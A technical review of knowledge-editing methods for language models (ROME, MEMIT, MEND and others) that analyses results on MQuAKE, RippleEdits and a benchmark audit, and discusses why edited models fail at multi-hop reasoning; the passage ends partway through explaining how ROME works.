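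Write $f^*$ for the edited model, $t_r(s)$ for the prompt that asks for relation $r$ of subject $s$, $C^*$ for the new chain, $Q$ for the three wordings and $a^*$ for the new answer. The scores for one item are then

$$\text{instance-wise} = \mathbb{1}\Big[\bigwedge_{(s,r,o)\in C^*} f^*(t_r(s)) = o\Big], \qquad \text{multi-hop} = \mathbb{1}\Big[\bigvee_{q\in Q} f^*(q) = a^*\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first condition joins its parts with "and", the second with "or".

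The multi-hop score is generous because an item counts as correct if the model answers any one of its three wordings correctly. If a method scores 7%, the model may have answered as few as 2.3% of the individual questions correctly. The rule also gives some protection against awkward wording. In the WALL-E item, the second and third wordings ask about "the company" that employed the creator, which suits Pixar better than a university.

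### Results for methods that change the weights

Zhong and colleagues tested MEND, ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning continued ordinary training on the new facts, but changed only one layer and limited how far its weights could move. The researchers applied each item's edits to a fresh copy of GPT-J and asked the questions twice, once for a direct answer and once with worked examples that prompted the model to write out its steps.

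| Method | False facts: edit-wise | False facts: instance-wise | False facts: multi-hop, direct | False facts: multi-hop, written steps | Real changes: edit-wise | Real changes: multi-hop, direct | Real changes: multi-hop, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (old answers count as correct) | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% | – | 34.3% | 46.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
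| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% | 99.0% | 16.0% | 38.2% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% | 100% | 0.3% | 11.3% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% | 100% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

With MEMIT, GPT-J recalled 96.2% of the false facts but answered only 7.0% of the items that depended on them. For Vicuna, a model with 7 billion weights, the figures were 95.8% and 4.9%.

It would be unfair to expect 91.3%, the share of items for which the model recalls the whole chain, because the unedited GPT-J recalled every chain and still answered only 40.5% of the items. If editing left its ability to chain facts unchanged, MEMIT should score about

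$$0.913 \times 40.5\% \approx 37\%.$$

The actual score is about a fifth of that.

Even 37% may be too high a standard for direct answers, because nobody filtered the original questions for remembered pairings. Articles that mention both WALL-E and Emeryville may have helped the model with the original question, but no ordinary article links WALL-E to Beijing. Losing that help probably explains some of the drop from 40.5% to 7.0%. Yang, Kassner and colleagues found a threefold difference between unfiltered and filtered questions. If the same difference applied to GPT-J, which nobody has checked, the standard would be closer to 12% than 37%.

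Letting the model write out its steps is a fairer test, because it can state the first new fact and then use it. ROME's score rises to 19.9%, about 60% of what the same calculation would predict. Zhong and colleagues describe even these results as catastrophic failure, but the results are more mixed when broken down by chain length.

| Written steps, false facts | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
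|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 39.5% | 31.1% | 52.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 11.3% | 13.4% | 9.6% |
| ROME | 37.3% | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| MEMIT | 23.3% | 4.7% | 5.1% |

GPT-J answered two-hop questions almost as well after ROME's edits as before them, but its accuracy fell sharply on longer chains. Longer chains can also contain more edits, and ROME's score fell from 23.7% on items with one edit to 5.0% on items with four, so the effects of chain length and number of edits are hard to separate.

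ROME did not do as well on the real changes. Although most of those questions also have two hops, it scored only 11.3% with written steps, compared with MEND's 38.2%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that MEND may be particularly good at certain relations, such as head of state. All the real edits concern who holds a position, so MQuAKE-T covers a narrow range of facts. The unedited model's 46.8% is somewhat inflated because the researchers accepted outdated answers from it, such as the name of an earlier office-holder.

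Someone maintaining a real system would want to make many edits at once, so Zhong and colleagues also applied the edits from groups of items together, up to the full set. In these tests, the model wrote out its steps before answering.

| Items edited together | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|
| False facts: 1 | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| False facts: 100 | 10.5% | 9.6% |
| False facts: 1,000 | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| False facts: 3,000 | 5.4% | 6.1% |
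| Real changes: 1 | 4.8% | 38.2% |
| Real changes: 100 | 1.0% | 17.4% |
| Real changes: 500 | 0.2% | 12.7% |
| Real changes: 1,868 | 0.0% | 4.6% |

Even MEMIT, the method built for large batches, lost more than half its score on the false facts. The multi-hop scores don't show whether the model retained fewer of the new facts in a large batch or retained them but failed to use them.

In *Cross-Lingual Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing*, Khandelwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) made a multilingual version of MQuAKE. They translated one edit per item into seven languages, including German and Swahili, and kept English as an eighth. With LLaMA 2, fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT all averaged under 5% multi-hop accuracy. Weight edits already did badly when both the edits and the questions were in English, so it is hard to tell from this result how much the change of language lowers accuracy.

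Zhong and colleagues conclude that editing methods hard-code new facts locally instead of integrating them with the other facts the model stores. Their scores fit this description but don't identify the cause. Factual shortcuts may survive the edit, or the edit may damage the rest of the chain. MQuAKE checks only whether the new answer appears, so an old answer, an unrelated one and a refusal all score zero.

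### RippleEdits: what should change and what should not

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of consequences at about the same time, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They call the facts that an edit should change its *ripple effect*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, also checks nearby facts that should stay the same. It contains 2,000 recent additions to Wikidata, 1,000 false edits to randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false edits to popular ones.

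One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows what each of the six criteria tests in this case. The last column gives the scores of GPT-2 XL after MEMIT edits to popular subjects.

| Criterion | What the edited model should answer about Prince | MEMIT, popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince. | 6.7% |
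| Compositionality I | The profession of Prince's sibling can now be Carminowe's profession. | 45.2% |
| Compositionality II | The founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) has Carminowe as a sibling. | 21.2% |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has Carminowe as a sibling. | 100% |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister. | 100% |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same person as before. | 24.3% |

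Both compositionality tests use two-hop questions. The edited fact is the first step of the chain in the first test and the last step in the second.

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that the model had accepted, and only questions whose underlying facts it could recall beforehand. For instance, they asked about an edited person's new siblings only if the model already knew who the new parent's children were. A low score therefore can't simply reflect a failed edit or missing knowledge.

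The 24.3% for relation specificity is especially bad. The model had these facts right before the edit, and the edit should not have affected them, yet afterwards it got about three-quarters of them wrong. CounterFact's specificity test misses this damage because it only covers other subjects. After an edit to a fact about Prince, for example, the model could still pass the test by answering correctly about Tyka Nelson, even if it now got most other facts about Prince wrong.

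MEMIT's average of 49.6% across the six scores here hides much of this, because two of the scores are perfect and the other four average 24%. The perfect score for preservation is also easier to get than it looks, because the model only has to name any one of the old siblings.

Across all the models and subsets, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66%. Cohen and colleagues compared them with a method that leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". With the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, this method beat ROME by 29 points on average. The models could evidently work out many of the consequences of a new fact when it was in the prompt.

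Models got fewer of an edit's logical consequences right when the edited fact was about a popular subject. With GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects have more related facts that need to change. ROME did better on larger models, though the largest model they edited had only 20 billion weights.

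They also sorted 200 failures for each combination of model and method, which MQuAKE's scoring does not allow. With ROME, the model repeated the old answer in 20.5% to 27% of failures. In the rest, it declined to answer (31% to 45%) or gave a wrong or unrelated answer (34.5% to 42%). A surviving shortcut could explain the repeated old answers, but not easily the other failures. The sample seems to include questions whose old answer is still right, where repeating it is not a failure. Old answers therefore probably make up a larger share of failures on the questions whose answers should change.

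Newer methods and models have some of the same weaknesses. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces another weight-editing method, reports results for AlphaEdit on 100 edits to popular subjects. AlphaEdit scored 100% on aliases and preservation, 59.7% on relation specificity, 48.2% on the first compositionality test and 0% on the second. SUIT and MEMIT, the other two methods compared, also scored 0% on the second.

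One possible reason is that locate-then-edit methods tie the new fact to the subject's name. The question "Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records?" doesn't mention Prince, so the model would have to work out that he is the founder before the computation passes the edited layers. This can't fully explain the zeros, because ROME and MEMIT averaged 38% and 39% on the same criterion with GPT-2 XL. The three zeros may also partly reflect the small sample or the scoring.

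*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports relation specificity of 41% to 65% for edited versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, again on 100 popular edits. Small differences between these scores mean little, because different edits succeeded in different models, so the models were scored on different sets of questions. But all the scores are poor, since the models got 35% to 59% of a subject's other facts wrong after one edit.

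### What the audit found

In *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) checked MQuAKE for faulty items and found five kinds of error. (Shaochen Zhong led this audit, and Zexuan Zhong led the original work.)

| Error | 3,000 items with false facts | 1,868 items with real changes |
|---|---|---|
| An edit changes the right answer to an unedited item | 2,013 (67%) when 100 items are edited | 1,421 (76%) when 100 items are edited |
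| An edit changes the right answer to another edited item | 998 (33%) when all items are edited | 1 when all items are edited |
| Two edits give the same fact different objects | 3 | not given |
| All three wordings leave out part of the chain | 672 (22%) | 233 (12%) |
| Duplicate items | 4 | 4 |

The second error matters most for published scores, and two items about Helsinki show how it arises. One item asks who created the official language of the city where the Finnish politician Matti Vanhanen worked. Its edit changes Helsinki's official language from Finnish to Black Speech, a language from *The Lord of the Rings*, so the new answer is J. R. R. Tolkien. The other item asks who created the official language of the city where the games company Housemarque has its headquarters. Its edit changes the creator of Finnish from Mikael Agricola to William Shakespeare, so the expected answer is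 Shakespeare.

Each item is sound on its own. But with both edits applied, Housemarque is in Helsinki, the language of Helsinki is Black Speech, and Tolkien created Black Speech. The answer key still lists Shakespeare, so a model that follows every edit correctly is marked wrong. With all 3,000 items edited, even a perfect method could score only about 67%, and less if the incomplete questions are also unanswerable.

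The first error works the same way but affects items that nobody meant to edit. For example, one edit makes the Indian actor Kamal Haasan an American citizen, but a separate, unedited item asks which continent his country is in and still lists Asia as the correct answer. This error accounts for the audit's most alarming figure, 76%, but it does not affect the scores in the original paper, because Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested only the edited items. It matters to anyone who also checks that other answers stay the same, which Zhong, Lu and colleagues argue everyone should do.

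Incomplete questions are a problem even when researchers edit one item at a time. One item is supposed to ask about the religion of Albert Mohler's *employer*, but all three wordings ask about Mohler's own religion. The audit's count is approximate because it comes from a program that looked for synonyms of each relation, and no list of synonyms is complete.

### The repair and its effect on the rankings

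The auditors had a larger language model rewrite all the questions, removed the duplicates and made the conflicting edits agree. Clashes between items were harder to fix, because removing every item involved would have discarded much of the data. Their solution, *dynamic masking*, temporarily hides other items' edits if they would alter the chain being tested. For the Housemarque question, it hides the edit about Helsinki's language.

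This works only for methods that store edits outside the model, where software can hide one instantly. Nobody can remove a single edit from a model's weights before each question, so for weight edits the auditors selected 6,334 items whose edits never clash.

They measured the effect of the repair with GWalk, their own outside-store method, running on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. With all 3,000 items edited, correcting the clashes between edited items raised GWalk's score from 39.6% to 71.4%, rewriting only the questions raised it to 45.1%, and making all the corrections raised it to 71.5%. The gain from removing clashes is plausible, since they affected a third of the items. The result for 100 edited items is harder to accept, because accuracy on those items rose from 38% to 70% although the audit had found clashes in only 14 of them. Correcting 14 items can add at most 14 points, so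 something else must have differed between the two runs.

The errors in the original items lowered the scores of strong methods more than those of weak ones, because a method that rarely follows a chain correctly has few right answers to be marked wrong. With Vicuna and 1,000 items edited, GWalk scored 36.1% on the original items and 57.4% on the repaired ones. MeLLo, the method from the original MQuAKE paper that stores edits outside the model, scored 14.4% and 14.6%, so GWalk's lead nearly doubled.

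The ranking of methods did change in another comparison. PokeMQA, a later method, trains some of its components on the MQuAKE items outside the usual 3,000, which draw on the same 37 relations as those 3,000. On the 6,334 clash-free items, with Vicuna as the language model and all edits applied at once, PokeMQA scored 21.8% overall and MeLLo 6.8%. But on the items held back from training, PokeMQA scored 3.3% and MeLLo 4.6%. PokeMQA's overall lead came from items of the kind it had trained on, where it scored 30.8%.

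Rankings also depended on the underlying model. DeepEdit, another method that stores edits outside the model, scored under 1% with Vicuna, apparently because Vicuna didn't follow the format of DeepEdit's prompts. With Llama 3 and all 3,000 repaired items edited, DeepEdit scored 12.6% and MeLLo fell to 2.3%. The auditors' own method came first in nearly all their comparisons, so an independent rerun would be useful.

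### Which of the original conclusions survive

The main finding survives. When researchers edit one item at a time, no other item's edits can interfere, so clashes cannot explain why MEMIT scored 7.0%. Incomplete questions can explain only a little of it. After the auditors contacted them, the original researchers released a revised set of 3,000 items in September 2024, which removed the clashes between edited items but still contained 633 incomplete questions. The scores for GPT-J and Vicuna given earlier come from this revised set. If MEMIT failed all 633 and we drop them, its score becomes

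$$\frac{0.07 \times 3{,}000}{3{,}000 - 633} \approx 8.9\%.$$

Scores also still decline with larger batches of edits. MEMIT's score fell from 11.8% to 5.4% on the revised items and from 4.8% to zero on the real changes, where the audit found just one clash between edited items.

The clash-free set also tests weight edits, but less decisively. MEND scored between 7% and 13% overall across Vicuna, Mistral and Llama 3, and ROME scored under 1% with all three. These totals include unedited items, so ROME's near-zero score means that the models could no longer answer those either. ROME inserts one fact at a time, and making 100 or more edits may have broken the models. With 100 items edited by MEND, Vicuna got about 11% of the edited items right and 13% of the unedited ones, but without the original model's score we can't tell whether MEND damaged Vicuna or Vicuna was already this bad at the questions.

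Comparisons between strong methods on large batches of the original items are invalid. A published score of 60% with all 3,000 items edited could come from a nearly perfect method or from one that had learned to reproduce the faulty answer key. On the Housemarque question, for example, a method that missed the change to Helsinki's language would answer "Shakespeare" and be marked correct.

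## Old answers that survive an edit

MQuAKE's scores don't distinguish between kinds of wrong answers, so Ju and colleagues examined the answers themselves to see how often an edited model repeats the old one. They also wanted to know whether it does so because it learned from its training text to link the start of a chain of facts directly to the end.

They illustrate the problem with the question "Which continent will host the next Olympic Games?" Before the edit, the model stores two facts:

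- (next Olympic Games, host country, Japan)
- (Japan, continent, Asia)

The edit changes the host country from Japan to France, so a model that finds the host country and then its continent will now answer "Europe". But the Games and Asia may have appeared together so often in the training text that the model also stored a direct association, (next Olympic Games, continent of the host country, Asia). This triple does not include Japan, so the model can still answer "Asia" after the edit. This example is made up and is not one of the tested items.

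The separation is less clean in a model's weights than in theory. ROME and MEMIT tie the new fact to its subject, here the Games. The direct association also starts from the Games, so the edit might disturb it by accident. If the edit changed Japan's continent instead, its subject, Japan, would not appear in the question, and the direct association would be more likely to survive.

### How often the two ends appear together

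For each of the 3,000 MQuAKE items with false edits, Ju and colleagues counted how often the first entity and the original final answer appear in the same paragraph. They searched Wikipedia and a sample of about 10 billion tokens from Dolma, an open collection of training text. More than two-thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once in Wikipedia. The counts from the two sources had a correlation of 0.74, so the researchers used Wikipedia alone for the rest of the study.

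| First entity | Original answer | What the question asks for | Wikipedia | Dolma sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island | English | Language of its head of government | 42,754 | 21,279 |
| Twitter | United States of America | Citizenship of its chief executive | 35,435 | 205,862 |
| Fanta | Atlanta | Headquarters of its manufacturer | 25,834 | 72,910 |
| Jerry Rivers | Donald Trump | Head of state of his country | 0 | 0 |
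| Nick Rimando | London | Capital of the country where his sport began | 0 | 0 |

A count can be high even when the text doesn't link the two names in a useful way. For instance, "English" appears near almost any American place name. The Fanta count also looks too high, at about one paragraph for every 250 of Wikipedia's 6.41 million entries, possibly because a search for strings of letters would find "Fanta" inside "Fantasy" and "Fantastic".

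### The Knowledge Neurons evidence

Two names can appear together in the training text without the model learning to connect them. To look for shortcuts inside GPT-J, Ju and colleagues used Knowledge Neurons, a method that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2022. A neuron here is one of the values in the middle of a feed-forward block. The method raises one neuron $w$ from zero to its normal value $\bar{w}$ in $m$ steps, and adds up how strongly the probability $P$ of the correct answer responds:

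$$\text{Attr}(w) = \frac{\bar{w}}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\left(\frac{k}{m}\bar{w}\right)}{\partial w}.$$

With many small steps, this approaches $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is how much the answer's probability would fall if the neuron were switched off. The researchers used 20 steps and called a neuron crucial if it scored above 0.2.

A model that answers a multi-hop question by recalling each fact in turn should use many of the neurons that it uses for the separate single-hop questions. If $N_{\text{single}}$ is the set of crucial neurons for the single-hop questions and $N_{\text{multi}}$ the set for the multi-hop question, the overlap is

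$$O = \frac{|N_{\text{single}} \cap N_{\text{multi}}|}{|N_{\text{single}}|}.$$

Ju and colleagues treat low overlap as a sign of a shortcut. The table shows how the overlap varied with the threshold for calling a neuron crucial.

| Prompt and pair of names | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, 10 or fewer shared paragraphs | 3.09% | 3.41% | 7.67% |
| Direct answer, more than 10 | 2.40% | 2.89% | 6.76% |
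| Written steps, 10 or fewer | 3.01% | 3.61% | 8.08% |
| Written steps, more than 10 | 2.73% | 3.46% | 7.82% |

The overlap ratios are low partly because the single-hop questions together activate about ten times as many crucial neurons as the multi-hop question does. Even if the larger set included every crucial neuron for the multi-hop question, the overlap would be only about 10%.

The comparisons between rows are more informative, but the differences are all about one percentage point or less. Frequent pairs had the lower overlap every time, as the shortcut account predicts. Written steps gave a higher overlap than direct answers in five of six comparisons. But the researchers measured this after the model had written down the bridge, when the remaining question was close to single-hop, so the higher overlap is weak evidence of how the model answers directly.

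The method itself is also in dispute. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied it to grammar. In BERT, it identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that tends to come before plurals but doesn't require one. The neurons seemed to reflect which words appear together, and switching them off overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between singular and plural. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns", which they distinguish from knowledge.

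Ju and colleagues answer that such patterns can still show how a model reaches a decision. Their defence is reasonable, since a factual shortcut is itself an association between words. But a method that responds to word frequency may give different overlaps for common and rare pairs even if the model takes no shortcut.

### Sorting the wrong answers

The more direct evidence comes from what edited models say. Ju and colleagues edited GPT-J and the 7-billion-weight LLaMA 2 with three methods, then asked each multi-hop question in three wordings. The prompt contained 16 solved examples with direct answers. They sorted the failures into three groups:

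- the model got at least one of the single-hop questions wrong after the edit;
- it got all the single-hop questions right but gave the old answer to the multi-hop question;
- it got all the single-hop questions right but gave some other wrong answer.

They attribute the second group to shortcuts.

| Model and method | New answer at least once | A single-hop fact failed | Old answer at least once | Other wrong answer at least once |
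|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 23.0% | 33.0% | 19.0% | 43.8% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 8.9% | 39.9% | 14.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 9.0% | 33.4% | 19.2% | 51.5% |
| LLaMA 2, MEND | 20.0% | 43.6% | 21.0% | 39.0% |
| LLaMA 2, ROME | 12.2% | 25.4% | 24.1% | 58.5% |
| LLaMA 2, MEMIT | 12.6% | 32.0% | 21.6% | 53.7% |

Each row adds up to more than 100% because a model can answer the three wordings of one question differently.

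The paper says that about 20% of failures come from shortcuts. But the figures of 15% to 24% in the table are shares of all 3,000 items, including those with correct answers, and an item counts even if the model gave the old answer to only one wording. The paper also reports how many items had one, two or three old answers, so we can work out the share of individual answers. For GPT-J with MEMIT, it is

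$$\frac{1 \times 4.10 + 2 \times 3.63 + 3 \times 11.47}{3} \approx 15.3\%.$$

By the same calculation, 6.9% of the answers were correct, so old answers made up $15.3/93.1 \approx 16\%$ of the wrong ones. Across the six rows, the share ranges from 13% to 19%, so the claim of 20% is only a little too high. Leaving out items with a failed single-hop fact raises the share to between 21% and 32%. Even then, other errors are at least twice as common as old answers. Old answers were also a minority of the failures that Cohen and colleagues sorted after ROME edits.

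Ju and colleagues reason that if a model knows every new fact but still gives the old final answer, it must have skipped the intermediate steps. But it may instead have recalled the old intermediate answer, as in the example of the British Prime Minister's wife.

### Frequent and rare pairs

To connect the old answers with the training text, Ju and colleagues compared them with the co-occurrence counts. Items that produced more old answers had higher average counts, especially those that produced three. But a few pairs with tens of thousands of shared paragraphs can dominate an average, so it is a poor summary here.

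Their results for pairs with more than 10 shared paragraphs allow a better comparison. The percentages they report for this group are consistent with a size of 1,053 items. Subtracting these items from the full 3,000 gives approximate rates for the rest.

| Old answer at least once | More than 10 shared paragraphs | 10 or fewer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 25.8% | 15% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 18.8% | 12% |
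| GPT-J, MEMIT | 25.9% | 16% |
| LLaMA 2, MEND | 31.1% | 16% |
| LLaMA 2, ROME | 32.1% | 20% |
| LLaMA 2, MEMIT | 29.3% | 17% |

Old answers are clearly more common for frequent pairs. But there are more of the rarer pairs, and they account for about half of all the items with an old answer. A remembered pairing is a less convincing explanation for these items, though some of the names may appear together in training text outside Wikipedia.

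The models also gave the *new* answer more often for frequent pairs, so frequency affects more than shortcuts. With ROME, for example, GPT-J gave the new answer on 13.7% of frequent pairs, compared with 8.9% of all items. Chains that begin with Twitter or Rhode Island probably involve facts that the model knows well, which would make both the old and the new answer easier to produce. A fair test would compare pairs that differ in how often they appear together but match in how often each name appears alone.

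### Switching off the neurons

If shortcuts cause the old answers, removing the shortcuts should make the model give the new answers instead. Ju and colleagues tested this on the frequent pairs by finding the neurons that were crucial for all three wordings of a multi-hop question and setting those neurons to zero.

| Model and method | New answer, before → after | Old answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
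| GPT-J, MEND | 29.2% → 29.6% | 25.8% → 25.4% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 13.7% → 15.8% | 18.8% → 17.5% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 12.5% → 14.1% | 25.9% → 22.1% |
| LLaMA 2, MEND | 25.0% → 23.8% | 31.1% → 21.5% |
| LLaMA 2, ROME | 17.7% → 19.2% | 32.1% → 25.4% |
| LLaMA 2, MEMIT | 17.5% → 20.1% | 29.3% → 22.1% |

Old answers became less common in every row, though hardly at all for GPT-J with MEND. New answers increased in five of the six rows, by at most 2.7 points. The exception, LLaMA 2 with MEND, had the largest drop in old answers, almost 10 points, but also gave slightly fewer new answers. In most rows, old answers fell by more than new answers rose, so the models must often have replaced one wrong answer with another.

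This result doesn't establish where the old answers came from. The researchers chose neurons that raise the probability of the original answer, so switching them off should make that answer less likely whether the model produced it directly or reached it through the old bridge. Switching off the same number of random neurons would have shown how much of the change comes from general disruption. Ju and colleagues present the procedure as a partial remedy at best, because nobody can find and erase the neurons for every possible chain. They think a real solution has to come from changes to the original training.

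### Traces of the old fact

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) propose a different cause in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*. They argue that an edit leaves traces of the old single-hop fact, which a multi-hop question can reactivate. On this account, the model does follow the chain of facts, but it uses the old intermediate answer.

To measure what remains, they give the edited model the single-hop prompt and look at its *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. If $D_o$ is the logit of the old object, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the logits, the *retain score* is

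$$RS = \frac{D_o - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

After ROME edits to GPT-J, items with higher retain scores produced more old answers and fewer new ones. This fits the hypothesis, but the number of edits could also contribute to the pattern. The researchers add up the scores for an item with several edits, so items with more edits tend to have higher totals, and Zhong and colleagues had already found that ROME's accuracy falls as the number of edits grows. An average score per edit would have avoided this problem.

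Their remedy, KELE, erases the old fact while inserting the new one. It follows ROME's procedure but adds a penalty,

$$\mathcal{L}_e = \max(0,\, D_o - D_k),$$

where $D_k$ is the $k$-th highest logit. The penalty applies only while the old object ranks near the top, and a larger $k$ pushes it further down the list. This limit is there because suppressing the old object completely could damage other behaviour. The table averages three ways of prompting, one of which asks for written steps. It counts each wording separately, so the scores are stricter than MQuAKE's usual ones.

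| Method | GPT-J: new answer | GPT-J: old answer | GPT-2 XL: new answer | GPT-2 XL: old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 5.5% | 35.2% | 7.1% | 33.1% |
| MEMIT | 9.1% | 27.4% | 7.4% | 27.6% |
| ROME | 14.6% | 18.4% | 10.3% | 20.4% |
| KELE | 24.0% | 13.0% | 12.0% | 17.2% |

In the baseline (first row), unedited models give the "new" answer to 5% to 7% of questions by mistake, so a correct answer after an edit doesn't always show that the edit worked.

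KELE improved GPT-J considerably and GPT-2 XL slightly. It did slightly worse than ROME on CounterFact, with a specificity of 76.4% on GPT-J compared with ROME's 78.9%. Some of the gain may come from editing a deeper layer rather than from erasure, because KELE edited layer 12 of GPT-J in the MQuAKE tests, whereas ROME normally edits layer 5. Zhang, Fang and colleagues did find that old answers became rarer as they increased $k$, which suggests that erasure has an effect of its own. New answers were most frequent at $k = 1$, a mild setting, and then levelled off or declined.

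Old facts can also return when the question has only one step. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited Llama 3 and then put text about the old answer in front of the prompt. In their example, the edited model correctly completes "The President of the United States is", but goes back to the old name when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first. The editing method AlphaEdit scored 100% on efficacy in these tests, but with a Wikipedia summary of the old answer in front of the prompt, the model gave the old answer in 72.5% of cases. The researchers had selected cases that showed this failure, so the figure doesn't measure how common it is.

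A shortcut across a chain can't explain these results, because they don't involve a chain. Xie and colleagues traced the returning answer to attention in the later layers, which editing methods such as ROME do not change. They take this as evidence that the old fact is still stored there. But attention also copies words from earlier in the prompt, and every prefix in the experiment contained the old answer, so the model may have copied it. A prefix naming a third person instead of the old answer would help distinguish recall from copying.

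### Facts stored at more than one depth

A third explanation is that the edit changes the fact in one part of the network but not in another. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, give the example of an edit that changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for Spain's capital, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

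They studied how unedited GPT-J answers such questions. At the last word of the prompt, information about the bridge (Spain) peaked in layers 15 to 17, and information about the answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. Weakening the signal for the bridge in layers 17 to 19 lowered the probability of the answer, while weakening an unrelated word had no clear effect. The feed-forward blocks that responded to the bridge were in layers 17 to 21, well beyond the early layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. On this account, the model looks up Spain's capital in early layers when "Spain" appears in the question, but in deeper, unedited layers when it has to work out "Spain" first. *ACE* (2025) also attributes multi-hop failures partly to deeper layers that editing methods overlook.

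If this explanation is right, methods that edit early layers should do better when the edited fact comes first in the chain, and methods that edit late layers when it comes second. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) report both results in *CaKE*. The table compares ROME with WISE, which adds new weights at a late layer.

| Multi-hop accuracy | Llama 3, first fact edited | Llama 3, second fact edited | Qwen2.5, first fact edited | Qwen2.5, second fact edited |
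|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (early layer) | 16.7% | 7.8% | 10.6% | 8.3% |
| WISE (late layer) | 49.9% | 67.4% | 8.3% | 33.6% |

A surviving shortcut could explain ROME's pattern, because editing the first fact may disturb an association that starts from the same name, but it does not predict the reversed pattern for WISE. Depth alone also can't explain why ROME scores only 16.7% with Llama 3 when the edited fact comes first, since the model should then reach that fact in the early layers.

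### Shortcut questions in a newer model

Yao and colleagues also tested the shortcut account more directly, on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They selected questions that the model could answer even without the first relation. For example, a model may correctly complete "The capital city of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is" even without the words about the country and its location. They then used AlphaEdit to change the first fact, such as the country where the tower stands. A model relying on a fixed link between the tower and Paris should keep giving the old answer, but Llama 3 gave the new one in about 65% of cases.

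Yao and colleagues conclude that the model was reasoning through the bridge entity even when the question didn't mention it. The edit may instead have changed how the model represents the Eiffel Tower, which would have redirected the shortcut too. Editing the second fact would be a harder test, because its subject is the country, not the tower. The model may also have used shortcuts in the remaining 35% of cases. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an available shortcut will override an edit.

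Their own editing method trains small additions to every layer on tasks that require the model to use the new fact. After learning that someone is a citizen of Japan, for instance, the model might read that a book covers Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and then have to say which page covers that person's country. On MQuAKE's false edits, the method raised Llama 3's multi-hop accuracy to 57.3%, compared with 17.6% for ROME and 27.6% for the same kind of training on plain statements of the new facts. The method has no separate step to remove the old fact, so models can evidently learn to use a new fact much more often without one.

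One of their cases also shows that an edit can fail without bringing back the old answer. They changed the citizenship of the baseball player Eddie Mathews from American to British and asked for the capital of his country. The old answer was Washington, and the new one should have been London. The model answered Moscow after a MEMIT edit and Birmingham after an AlphaEdit edit.

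## New answers that appear where they do not belong

An edited model can also make the opposite mistake and give the new answer to a question with a different answer. For example, after an edit that names Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft, a model may answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which college Microsoft's founder attended. ROME is prone to this mistake, perhaps because of how it writes a fact into a model.

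### How ROME writes a fact

Liu and colleagues use one CounterFact edit as their running example. It changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should continue "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English".

ROME changes the feed-forward block of a middle layer, using the last token of the subject's name, here the end of "Darrieux". Meng and colleagues chose this place using causal tracing, their experiment with noisy names. They then tried edits at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL, and edits at that token in the middle layers worked best. ROME always uses the last token, although it isn't always the one that matters most. When GPT-2 XL recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, "Mitsubishi" mattered but "Electric" did not.

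A feed-forward block contains two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple non-linear function, turns the token's hidden state into a vector $k$. The second, $W$, turns $k$ into the block's output, $v = Wk$. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a store in which $k$ is a key and $v$ is the value stored under that key. For Darrieux, the key identifies her and the value holds what the model recalls about her.

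To find her key $k_*$, ROME runs the model on her name after several short random texts and averages the vectors at the last token. It then finds the new value $v_*$ by gradient descent, a search that adjusts a vector in small steps to reduce an error. The search leaves the weights alone. It replaces the block's output at "Darrieux" with a trial vector $z$ and looks for the $z$ that minimises

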